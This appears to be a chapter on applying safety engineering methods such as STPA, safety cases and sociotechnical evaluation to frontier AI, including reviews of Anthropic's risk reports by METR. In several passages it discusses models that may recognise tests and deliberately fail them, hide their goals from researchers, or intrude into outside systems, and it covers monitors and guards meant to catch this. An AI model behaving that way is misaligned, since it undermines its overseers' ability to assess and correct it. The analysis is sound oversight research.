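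Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reject some criticisms as based on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write the case only at the end of development. But they accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. They also point out that people could question any safety activity in the same way. That includes STPA, for which the evidence of advantages comes largely from its advocates' own comparisons. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reporting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to write a safety case free of the bias. If so, telling authors to be more objective won't help much, and the remedy has to come from changing how they write the case and who gets to challenge it.

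### Putting the doubts into the argument

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, computer scientists who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, have developed a stricter version called Assurance 2.0. Authors attach each possible objection, called a defeater, to the claim it challenges, then either answer it or admit that it stands. In the power station example, an obvious defeater for the third claim is that the model recognised the test and deliberately failed. The company answers that a copy trained to pass also failed. If a sceptic replies that the copy might have resisted the training, readers can see exactly where the two disagree.

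The weakness is that the authors choose which doubts to record, so an author who wants approval can list objections that are easy to answer. It would be better if outsiders could add defeaters and had to agree before the author marked one as resolved.

Anthropic's August report lists serious doubts, including that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. How much each doubt matters depends on how much of the argument it affects. The report's third claim is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four other claims support it, drawn from earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the actual training processes and the alignment assessment. Each of the four is worded more weakly, as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

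Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose a misaligned model would pass each of four checks one time in four, while an aligned model would always pass. For someone who began with even odds, four passes reduce the probability of misalignment to

$$\frac{(1/4)^4}{1+(1/4)^4} \approx 0.4\%.$$

Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that one flaw, such as a model that hides its goals whenever researchers look for them, makes all four checks useless. A misaligned model then passes all four with probability $0.1 + 0.9 \times (1/4)^4 \approx 0.10$, and the probability of misalignment after four passes is about 9 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the four real lines of evidence may share fewer weaknesses. But unlike a list of limitations at the end of a section, a diagram of claims and defeaters would show which claims each limitation undermines.

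### When the evidence changes after release

A safety case can also go out of date, as the Nimrod's original design did when engineers added refuelling equipment. Regular risk reports are one way to deal with this. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also revised its earlier assessment of known chemical and biological weapons because it had found an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content.

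Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this. But for most of a year, any argument that relied on those classifiers depended on a partly missing safeguard, and rereading the argument would not have revealed the gap. Somebody has to keep checking that the evidence is still true, which is the feedback that Leveson's control structures require.

### Bloomfield and Rushby on AI

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) compares AI safety frameworks with the way engineers assure an aircraft's flight controls. In outline, the engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards, write safety requirements and check that those requirements cover the hazards. They then specify how the system will work, verify that the finished system meets the specification and requirements, and write the assurance case.

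Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern aircraft has crashed because verification failed. Investigators have traced the failures to safety requirements that did not cover the hazards, as on the Boeing 737 MAX, where engineers had not dealt with the consequences of one faulty sensor. This supports much of what Leveson says, although Bloomfield and Rushby defend the kind of document she criticises. It also suggests that an AI company's list of dangers needs the closest scrutiny, because a company can test its model very thoroughly against an incomplete list. In Anthropic's August report, the claim that its threat modelling is sufficient takes up about two pages, while the claim about unknown pervasive misalignment takes up about twelve. Page counts are a crude measure, though, and an earlier part of the report describes the threats.

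Bloomfield and Rushby, like Dobbe, see open-ended uses and poorly understood workings as obstacles in general-purpose models. These obstacles make almost every step harder. American aviation regulators avoid part of this problem by certifying only aircraft, engines and propellers, and assessing software only as part of a particular aircraft.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby note that critical systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands, a far lower failure rate than testing can establish. Aviation engineers reach that level of confidence because, as well as testing the system, they understand almost completely how it works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that understanding infeasible for machine learning at present.

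Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend trusting the AI as little as possible. Simpler components that engineers can understand should act as guards, checking what the AI does while it runs and overriding it when necessary. The safety case then rests mainly on the guards. This works best where a guard can recognise danger without AI of its own. A guard on a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles, which normally takes machine learning, so they would add further guards of a different design and restrict where the car may drive.

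In 2024 they found no mention of such architectures in any company or government framework they examined. They compared the frameworks' reliance on adjusting the model itself to a fox guarding the henhouse. That criticism is now somewhat out of date, since Anthropic's August 2026 report describes sandboxes (restricted environments), monitoring and classifiers that block an agent's actions. But classifiers are usually trained models too, so engineers can't provide the same kind of assurance for them as for a simple mechanical interlock.

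### METR as the outside reviewer

Independent review can counter confirmation bias only if the reviewer has enough time and information and is willing to disagree. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the defence company that was supposed to check BAE's work on the Nimrod independently, approved the safety case without properly reading the reports.

In May 2026, METR reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February report that the risk from automated research was very low. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which favoured its conclusion. This is the kind of error one would expect if Leveson's objection is right, though a single error doesn't prove bias. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence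 alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) followed a similar pattern in their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low in July 2026, and attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

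The same finding of low risk can have different implications for the next model, depending on why the risk is low. If good alignment training keeps it low, the next model may be just as safe, but if limited ability does, the conclusion no longer applies once a more capable model arrives, just as with an inability argument. A method that would give a "low" rating whether or not the risk was low provides very little evidence, however carefully the company applies it.

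Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, that Anthropic announced better terms in October. Six METR staff would have nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

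Greater access led METR to disagree more sharply with Anthropic. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still disclose the redactions, and it described in general terms what was missing.

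Preparing for a review can also help a company find problems itself. Anthropic discovered the fourth of its models' intrusions into outside systems while gathering transcripts to share with METR, after its own automated search had missed them. METR has also written its own assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might run without authorisation. This answers Leveson's objection more directly than reviewing a company's own argument does, because an outside author has no product to launch.

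A safety case can still work if it is confidential. Aircraft passengers don't read the safety documents, but rely on a regulator that can ground the aircraft. METR can tell the public that a company's argument is inadequate, but it can't stop the company from using the model. In Leveson's terms, METR provides feedback, but the control action is still up to the company that wrote the safety argument.

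## Evaluations that include users and society

Much of the evidence in an AI company's safety argument comes from tests of the model alone. In October 2023, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that such tests can't determine whether a system is safe, because the same ability may harm people in one setting and not in another. They credit Leveson with this point and want evaluators of generative AI to look beyond a system's separate parts, as safety engineers learned to do.

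They sort evaluations into three layers, and each layer takes in more of the context:

- **Capability:** what the AI system and its technical parts do, including its training data and filters.
- **Human interaction:** what happens to the people who use the system or see its output.
- **Systemic impact:** what happens to institutions, the economy and the natural environment once many people use it.

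The layers do not have to be evaluated in sequence. Economists, for instance, can study how a comparable older technology affected jobs before the new model has finished training.

### Misinformation at each layer

Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as an example. At the capability layer, evaluators measure how often the system states falsehoods. The TruthfulQA benchmark tests whether a model repeats false beliefs it picked up from human writing, and other tests compare its statements with Wikipedia or a database of facts. People can also check the answers, but this is slow, and the results go out of date when the facts change, as they did during the Covid-19 pandemic.

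How dangerous content is depends on more than whether it is false. A genuine photograph with the wrong caption may fool more people than a realistic video of a cat scuba diving, which is unlikely to fool anyone. At the human interaction layer, researchers therefore test what people believe, for example by asking them to tell synthetic images from real ones or by measuring whether AI-written propaganda changes their political views. Such experiments can also reveal the side effects of a remedy, such as when labelling some content "fake" makes people more likely to believe unlabelled content.

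At the systemic layer, researchers track trust in the news across whole populations or measure how much synthetic material is in circulation. One study compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in places with different levels of access to ChatGPT.

| Layer | What to measure | Method | Who is best placed to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | False or convincing output | Benchmarks, human fact-checkers, deliberate attacks | The model's developer |
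| Human interaction | Whether people are deceived or persuaded | Experiments, user studies, monitoring of use | The company that builds the product |
| Systemic impact | Public trust, spread of synthetic content | Population surveys, pilot studies, forecasts | Governments and other outside bodies |

Weidinger and colleagues stress that these responsibilities overlap, and that independent auditors should test capabilities too. They also want developers to have no access to the tests used for public assurance, because developers who see a test tend to improve the score without necessarily improving the system.

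A small calculation shows why the second layer matters. Ignoring people who never read the answer, the chance that an answer misleads its reader is

$$P(\text{misled}) = P(\text{false}) \times P(\text{believed} \mid \text{false}).$$

Suppose model A answers 5 per cent of questions falsely and users believe a fifth of those answers. Model B answers only 2 per cent falsely, but it sounds so authoritative that users believe four-fifths of them. Model A misleads people on 1 per cent of questions and model B on 1.6 per cent, yet a benchmark that counts only false answers would rank model B as better.

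The third layer can't just add another factor to this product, because a single falsehood may reach almost no one or spread widely. In May 2023 an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon led several news outlets to report a real one, and the US stock market briefly dipped. How far such an image spreads depends on what editors and fact-checkers do, which testing the image generator can't measure.

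### What evaluators were actually measuring

The DeepMind team also collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that it and its reviewers knew of in October 2023. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reports that 85.6 per cent of them tested capability, 9.1 per cent human interaction and 5.3 per cent systemic impact.

In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024), Rauh, Marchal and colleagues then searched more systematically, through academic databases, policy organisations' websites and the documentation of major models. They found more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023. Most still tested the model in isolation. Most also covered only text, with four evaluations of audio output and none of video.

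Even the best-covered subject, toxic output and unfair representation, was evaluated narrowly. Of the 95 evaluations on it, 23 per cent measured bias through associations between occupations and two genders. Researchers had built two early tests of this kind, Winogender and WinoBias, for the narrower task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers then reused them as general tests of bias, and others applied the idea to image generators. A model could do well on such a test and still show bias based on age, religion or disability.

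The percentages probably understate how much researchers know about society, because a count gives the same weight to a benchmark that runs overnight as to a study of an entire country. Both surveys also left out research that nobody had applied to generative AI, such as older work on trust in the media. Rauh and Weidinger worked on both, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Still, these limitations are unlikely to fully explain a ratio of sixteen capability tests to one study of systemic impact.

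The figures describe 2023, and a large 2025 study only partly updates them. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored how much detail each gave on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, and 3 meant enough detail to understand the result.

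Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations 2.64. The comparison favours the outsiders, because Reuel and colleagues found most of their work by searching for evaluations of these subjects, while a developer that said nothing about a subject scored 0. Still, the developers' low score shows how much they leave out. Only about 8 per cent of their reports mentioned the working conditions of labellers and moderators, which outsiders can hardly study without the company's help. The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. Reuel and colleagues also report a decline for bias, but it is less clear because the score rose again in the last quarter they covered.

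The study deliberately left out effects on people and society, because these depend on how people use a model, which its developer often doesn't know. It therefore can't show whether the second and third layers have received more attention since 2023, but it does show that many developers publish little even about matters within their control.

### 1,298 people and a medical chatbot

A randomised experiment from 2025 illustrates what the middle layer can reveal. For *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems, drawn from a set of ten. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, with options ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models or to a control group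 that could use any source they liked.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used the models did no better than the control group. Some left out symptoms the model needed, and some did not use a correct suggestion. The researchers also tested simulated patients in place of the participants, which is much cheaper, but the simulations did not predict how real people would fare.

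The participants were acting out someone else's illness, and a person in real pain might describe their symptoms more carefully. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are also well out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's chatbots. A newer model may be better at asking about missing symptoms. But higher scores on the written cases would not have fixed this problem, because the models' scores for naming conditions were already close to the maximum.

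### Measurement without a controller

Weidinger and colleagues kept two of Leveson's main ideas, that context matters and that safety emerges from interactions, but left out her control structure and safety constraints. The layers in their DeepMind framework resemble her hierarchy only superficially. Each level of her hierarchy controls the one below it, whereas each wider layer of the framework only adds to what the evaluator examines.

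They say who should carry out each evaluation. They also want results to have consequences, and say that companies need arrangements for delaying a release or suspending a product. But they don't specify which result should lead to which action, or who has to take it. They also don't explain how to combine the layers if, say, a model passes its benchmarks while public trust is falling.

Suppose a chatbot answers questions about an election. An engineer using STPA might start from the hazard that the chatbot gives voters a wrong polling date they are likely to believe. The constraint would be that the chatbot must never state a date that did not come from the election authority. A product manager could enforce this by switching off answers about polling dates, and would get feedback from a daily comparison of the chatbot's dates with the official ones. Switching the answers off only after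 the polls had closed would be an unsafe control action. A survey showing that trust in elections had fallen by two points might alert the manager to a problem, but it wouldn't identify the constraint or anyone responsible for it.

The framework helps people find hazards but doesn't require them to remove or control those hazards, so it falls short of system safety as the discipline defines it. It is closer to a plan for the feedback channels of a control structure that somebody else still has to build. This is only a minor criticism of Weidinger and colleagues, who call their subject evaluation and say that evaluation can't make a system safe by itself. The gap would matter more if a company offered results from all three layers as proof that it practised system safety.

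Leveson's distinction between hazards and losses also suggests that evaluators should put more effort into studying how people interact with AI systems. A fall in public trust is a loss, and politicians, newspapers and rival products all contribute to it. A false answer is only the output of a component. The hazard is the state between the two, in which a person believes the answer and is about to act on it. That state is close to the harm, but a designer can still intervene, for instance by showing sources or asking another question. Studies of human interaction examine this state, yet they made up less than a tenth of the 2023 collection.

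Later work by overlapping groups moves a little closer to system safety. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) discuss safety engineering before AI safety in their chapter on safety. They too find that evaluators concentrate on the model, and they call for research on how assistants affect one another. If thousands of people's assistants all try to book the same few medical appointments, for example, each may serve its user well while together they overwhelm the clinic. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws three lessons from transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals, which are that metrics should reflect real-world performance, that they should improve over time, and that the field needs institutions for evaluation. The third is the most relevant to control. Drug trials, for example, matter as much as they do because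 a regulator can keep a drug off the market.

### The sociologists' "sociotechnical"

Weidinger and colleagues also draw on a tradition that takes little from engineering. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) criticizes definitions of fairness that consider only the algorithm. It bases this criticism on science and technology studies, a field in which sociologists, anthropologists and historians examine how people make and use technology.

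Their main example is a program that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. Suppose it recommends detaining 30 per cent of defendants in each of two groups, so it treats them equally by that measure. Judges follow every recommendation for the first group. For the second, they follow every recommendation to detain but overrule one in ten recommendations to release. They then detain 30 per cent of the first group and

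$$0.30 + 0.10 \times 0.70 = 37\%$$

of the second. The program's guarantee of equal treatment was correct, but it did not cover the judges.

Leveson's STPA could handle this example, since its diagram would include the judge as a controller. But a safety engineer then needs a definition of the loss and a constraint that always holds, and Selbst and colleagues doubt that anyone should fix the meaning of fairness in this way. ProPublica journalists called the COMPAS risk score unfair because its error rates differed between groups, while its makers defended it because it was equally accurate for each group. There is no mathematical way to decide which measure a court should use. Selbst and colleagues add that fairness is partly about procedure and that societies keep arguing over it, so writing one definition into code means taking a side in that argument.

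Sociologists also pay more attention to power. When two identical hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians used the new machines in an existing struggle over who could operate them and interpret the results. A control diagram drawn before the scanners arrived would have shown the official lines of authority but not the struggle. An engineer could redraw the diagram later but might treat the conflict as a disturbance to remove, while a sociologist would ask who gained from it.

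The approaches differ most in where they begin. STPA usually begins with a system that someone wants to build or operate, and the three-layer framework with an AI system to evaluate. Selbst and colleagues would first ask whether anyone should build the system. A court that wants to detain fewer people before trial could compare the risk score with releasing all defendants accused of non-violent crimes. If that simpler policy worked better, even a thorough evaluation of the score would not show it unless the evaluation compared the two.

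The engineers have some reason to demand a fixed constraint. A program has to use some rule today, even if people are still arguing about it, and leaving the rule vague usually means that a programmer chooses it. Selbst and colleagues can fairly insist that the people affected have a way to challenge the rule and get it changed. Weidinger and colleagues similarly think that the threshold for "safe enough" in an evaluation needs to come from a legitimate process, such as public deliberation that includes those at risk.

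Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, brought the argument to a wider audience in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), an editorial in *Science*. They noted that AI companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and concluded that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers. In November 2023, Lazar helped organise a meeting between AI safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). According to the Stanford McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, which co-hosted the meeting, much AI safety work leaves out community advocacy groups, though their exact role remained an open question.

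Some people think this stretches the word "safety" too far. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund objected that it confuses threats to civilisation with complaints about who appears in generated pictures. Solana is right that these harms differ enormously in scale, but a broad definition doesn't make them equally important. Aviation safety covers both crashes and burns from spilled coffee without treating them as equally serious. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that people should judge each effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits. That still allows them to put extinction first.

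### Effects that arrive too late

Even with better definitions, evaluation at the systemic layer would be difficult because effects on society take time to appear, and by then the technology may be hard to change. Weidinger and colleagues discuss this as Collingridge's dilemma, named after the writer David Collingridge, in which later evaluations are more accurate than early ones but have less influence on the technology.

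Small effects are particularly hard to detect, even when they harm many people. Suppose a chatbot raises the share of users who develop a serious problem from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent. With 100 million users, that is another 100,000 people. An experiment would need about 163,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. That is more than 250 times as many participants in total as the medical chatbot study had.

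Even a large effect can be hard to attribute. If trust in the news falls after a chatbot's release, an election or a scandal may be to blame. Weidinger and colleagues suggest releasing a system in stages and monitoring what happens, which gives researchers something to compare. Suppose trust falls from 60 to 54 per cent in regions that have the chatbot, and from 60 to 56 per cent in regions that don't have it yet. The estimated effect is

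$$(54 - 60) - (56 - 60) = -2$$

percentage points, provided that trust would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both places.

This is a good reply for harms that stay where the product is, such as bad medical advice in a hospital testing it. It is weaker for misinformation, because a fake video made in one region will reach the others, lowering trust there too and making the chatbot look less harmful than it is. A pilot can also miss effects that appear only when nearly everyone uses a product, or find effects that later disappear. And a pilot realistic enough to be informative exposes real people to the risk.

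Monitoring shows a company what its users ask, but not what they believe a month later. Interviews and follow-up surveys help with this. Logs also rarely show whether the product caused a change, which controlled experiments help determine.

Staged release also protects people only if somebody can stop the next stage and has decided in advance what result would make them stop it. If a product runs on a company's own servers, the company can halt the rollout or withdraw the product. But once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded, so it has to find any evidence against publishing before it does so.

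## Whether the borrowing changed research practice

An AI researcher can cite Leveson and still test models exactly as before. Whether Leveson influenced AI safety research therefore depends on which of four degrees of *uptake* (adoption of an idea) one means.

| Degree | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Researchers refer to work on system safety | Reference lists |
| Vocabulary | Researchers describe AI in its terms | Words such as "hazard" and "control structure", used with a stable meaning |
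| Method | Somebody analyses a particular system | Losses, a control structure and unsafe control actions that another analyst could check |
| Decision | Somebody with authority acts differently because of the analysis | A changed design or a delayed launch, with records that trace it to the analysis |

A group can skip a degree of borrowing. For example, an engineer might draw a control structure for a company's agents without having read Leveson, and a count of citations would miss this. Citations are easy to count, but companies seldom publish the reasons for their decisions, so there is least evidence about whether the borrowing changed those decisions, which is the degree that matters most. Hendrycks and Mazeika mostly borrowed from Leveson by citing her and using her vocabulary, since they adapted one of her diagrams without working through it. The hazard analyses by Mylius and by Carlucci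 and colleagues are clear cases of borrowed method.

### What surveys of the field measure

Several surveys describe AI safety research as a whole, but none counts how often researchers use system safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) came closest in *AI Safety for Everyone*. On 1 November 2023, they searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research. They also traced related work from eleven influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 candidates to 383. The largest group of these papers dealt with noisy or unusual data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety research is a natural extension of older safety practice, because work on keeping agents within constraints resembles control theory and work on accurate classifiers resembles reliability engineering.

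The analogy is their own, and Leveson would reject part of it because she distinguishes reliability from safety. The review's design would also hide much of the use of STPA. Its search terms included "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", so it was bound to find a lot of research on robustness. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh then excluded papers tied to one application that offered no wider lessons, and most of the early STPA papers on machine learning were about particular machines such as cars and ships. The review is itself an example of uptake by citation, since it cites Leveson's book, Dobbe's 2022 chapter and two of Rismani's studies.

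In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,780 AI safety papers with those of 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. They used software that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how closely the lists matched. The safety abstracts grew more similar to the average ethics abstract over the years. Safety researchers may be taking up social questions, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that AI writing tools may also be making scientific prose more uniform. In either case the result concerns vocabulary, and they warn that one community can invoke the other's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing its own methods.

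Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes with whom. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 about safety or ethics. They labelled each author as pure safety, pure ethics or mixed, based on the keywords in their papers. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one community.

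That figure describes fewer people than it seems to. Of the authors with at least two papers, who make up the network, 51 per cent are mixed. Roytburg and Miller also give separate rates of 73.5 per cent for safety authors and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors. All three rates fit together exactly if the calculation leaves out every link that involves a mixed author. For each link between the two pure groups, there are then $0.735/0.265 \approx 2.77$ links within safety and $0.682/0.318 \approx 2.14$ within ethics, so the share that stays within a group is

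$$\frac{2.77 + 2.14}{2.77 + 2.14 + 1} \approx 83.1\%.$$

The pure groups are still divided, because more of these links stay within a group than the roughly half expected from random pairing. But the headline figure leaves out the people most likely to connect the two groups.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the two communities. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of this concentration would exist even if the two communities were not divided.

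The divide, however wide, is weak evidence about Leveson's influence, because two communities can borrow from the same engineer without writing a paper together, as Hendrycks in Berkeley and Dobbe in Delft did. People also influence one another in ways that author lists don't record. Dobbe, Hendrycks, Mylius and AJung Moon, a co-author of Rismani's, were all informal reviewers of the 2026 international report by Bengio and colleagues.

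Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined how the community concerned with existential risk produces and spreads its ideas through online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They described how money from the FTX Future Fund expanded this community in 2022, before the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund went bankrupt. Their account helps explain how system safety reached the community, since *Pragmatic AI Safety* and the early reviews of Leveson's book were forum posts. Hazard analysis is not among the practices they studied, but that doesn't show that the community didn't use it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own institutions avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Regular contact with engineering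 departments could be one of those strengths.

### Who carries out the analyses

People outside the AI companies wrote the main hazard analyses of frontier AI. Mylius lists only a personal website on the title page. Barrett and four colleagues worked through Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, and one of the five also belongs to the physics department at King's College London. Their research question came from Richard Mallah of the Centre for AI Risk Management and Alignment. The Carlucci team has one researcher at Oxford, one at the nonprofit SaferAI and two who are independent. They presented their paper at a workshop attached to a large machine-learning conference in Seoul.

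The group of researchers is also small. Sean Fillingham co-wrote both the Barrett and the Carlucci papers, and Barrett's team thanks Mylius for advice. The similarity of the papers' conclusions is therefore less surprising and less informative than it would be if the teams were independent.

None of these authors lists a frontier developer as an employer. They could apply the method but had no authority to order design changes.

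University researchers have worked on AI systems with clearer boundaries, as Rismani and Dobbe did with welfare and medical software. Matthew Walsh and David Schulker of Carnegie Mellon University applied CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), the accident-investigation counterpart of STPA, to nearly 100 recorded incidents involving AI. They were due to present the results at a workshop, according to MIT's *2025 STAMP Workshop Program / Schedule* (2025).

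### STPA inside Google

Google, a frontier developer, does employ people who use STPA, though on other products. They are site reliability engineers, who keep services such as Maps running. In a pilot study that Mylius cites, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a Google service. Doing the analysis before the service was built would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. In a 2024 article for USENIX, an association of computing professionals, Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss of Google described how the method had spread.

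Their main example is a program that saves computing resources by cutting the quota of any internal service that consistently uses less than its quota. In 2021 the program received a far too low figure for one critical service and, working exactly as designed, calculated a quota well below what the service needed. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could object, but nobody had set it up to notify anyone. When the cut took effect, it caused a significant outage. An analyst using STPA would ask what happens if the program's feedback is wrong, and what feedback reaches the people who are supposed to object.

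Falzone and Sloss report that each analysis takes weeks of engineering time and that the analyses have uncovered hundreds of dangerous scenarios. Engineers responded with quick fixes and planned redesigns, so in this case the method affected decisions. But the evidence comes from people who promote the method, and they don't say how many of the scenarios an ordinary review would have caught. Klein, in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, similarly reports that a Google team prevented major incidents, which is hard to verify because the incidents never happened. Falzone and Sloss say that Google has "adopted" STAMP, but Google's page on the model says that the company is "exploring" it.

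Google's engineers have also adapted STPA to make it more practical for commercial software, as they discuss in the Google podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*. They also teach it. At a workshop in March 2026, Thomas, Klein and Holthaus had participants draw a control structure for the engineers who respond to software outages (*STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, 2026).

Falzone and Sloss disagree in part with Kroll and colleagues, who praised Google's error budgets as a way to make managers respect safety. An error budget works for short interruptions to a service. Falzone and Sloss say the budget for privacy breaches and lost data would have to be zero, and that engineers need to design controls that prevent these losses altogether.

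No frontier developer appears to have published an STPA of its models or its own use of them. MIT's 2025 programme lists no such talk, although one slot has no title. A lack of expertise can't easily explain this at Google. A model with open-ended uses is harder to analyse than a program that adjusts quotas, but a coding agent inside the company depends on permissions, review queues and alerts, which resemble the systems Google's reliability engineers already study.

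The analysis does not have to take long, either. In another talk on the MIT programme, Garrett Holthaus and Ben Ram of Google described using STPA to analyse how Google managed one of its programmes. Three people spent a total of 45 hours on it, and the method helped them identify unclear or unassigned responsibilities. Carlucci and colleagues found gaps of this kind in AI companies' public frameworks, and a developer could look for them internally in about a week of one person's time.

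Companies may also get more credit for work other than system safety analysis. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first in risk assessment because of its broader set of evaluations and its work with external testers. A company that wants a better grade therefore has more reason to add tests than to publish a control structure.

MIRI has become more demanding about developers' safety engineering. In 2015, Soares left this work to the developers because he thought they would do it anyway. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) examines five developers' safety frameworks and concludes that they fall short of what mature fields expect of a risk assessment.

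### What the rules ask for

Regulators could demand analyses that companies don't volunteer. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should write scenarios for severe risks, model how each risk could come about, test their models and keep monitoring them after release. Their methods should be state of the art, but the code doesn't prescribe one, so a company could meet it using STPA or another method.

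The code's definition of loss of control, which Barrett and colleagues quote, is broad enough to cover organisational causes. For example, people have lost the ability to reliably shut down a model if the only manager who can authorise a shutdown is asleep. But nearly all the causes the code lists concern the AI itself, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in its goals. A developer who used the list as a guide might overlook organisational causes.

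California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. It also covers a company's internal governance and the risks from its own use of its models, so it goes well beyond pre-release testing. But a company can describe its committees without saying what information each committee receives or how quickly it can act. Carlucci and colleagues add that neither SB 53 nor the European rules define loss of control precisely enough to guide consistent oversight.

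In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues set out an Oxford-led research agenda with no legal force. They want a risk assessment to begin with a system's intended uses, the relevant features of the developer's organisation and the setting in which people will use the system. This approach is close to system safety, and they describe its application to frontier AI so far as "comparatively limited". Much of their content draws on ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. One of their example safety goals, "no single failure shall cause loss of life", would not rule out a fatal accident in which nothing fails.

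None of the three therefore requires anyone to draw a control structure or look for unsafe control actions. A regulator who wanted to require this could cite J3307, the first standard for STPA, from the engineering body SAE International. The Nimrod's safety case is a warning that a company could meet such a requirement with paperwork alone.

### Would companies have done the same anyway?

AI companies now monitor their models, stack safeguards and report incidents. These practices resemble those of system safety but may have developed without its influence. Computer-security teams were logging activity, restricting access, layering defences and reporting breaches long before anyone applied STPA to a language model, and laws now require some of these practices.

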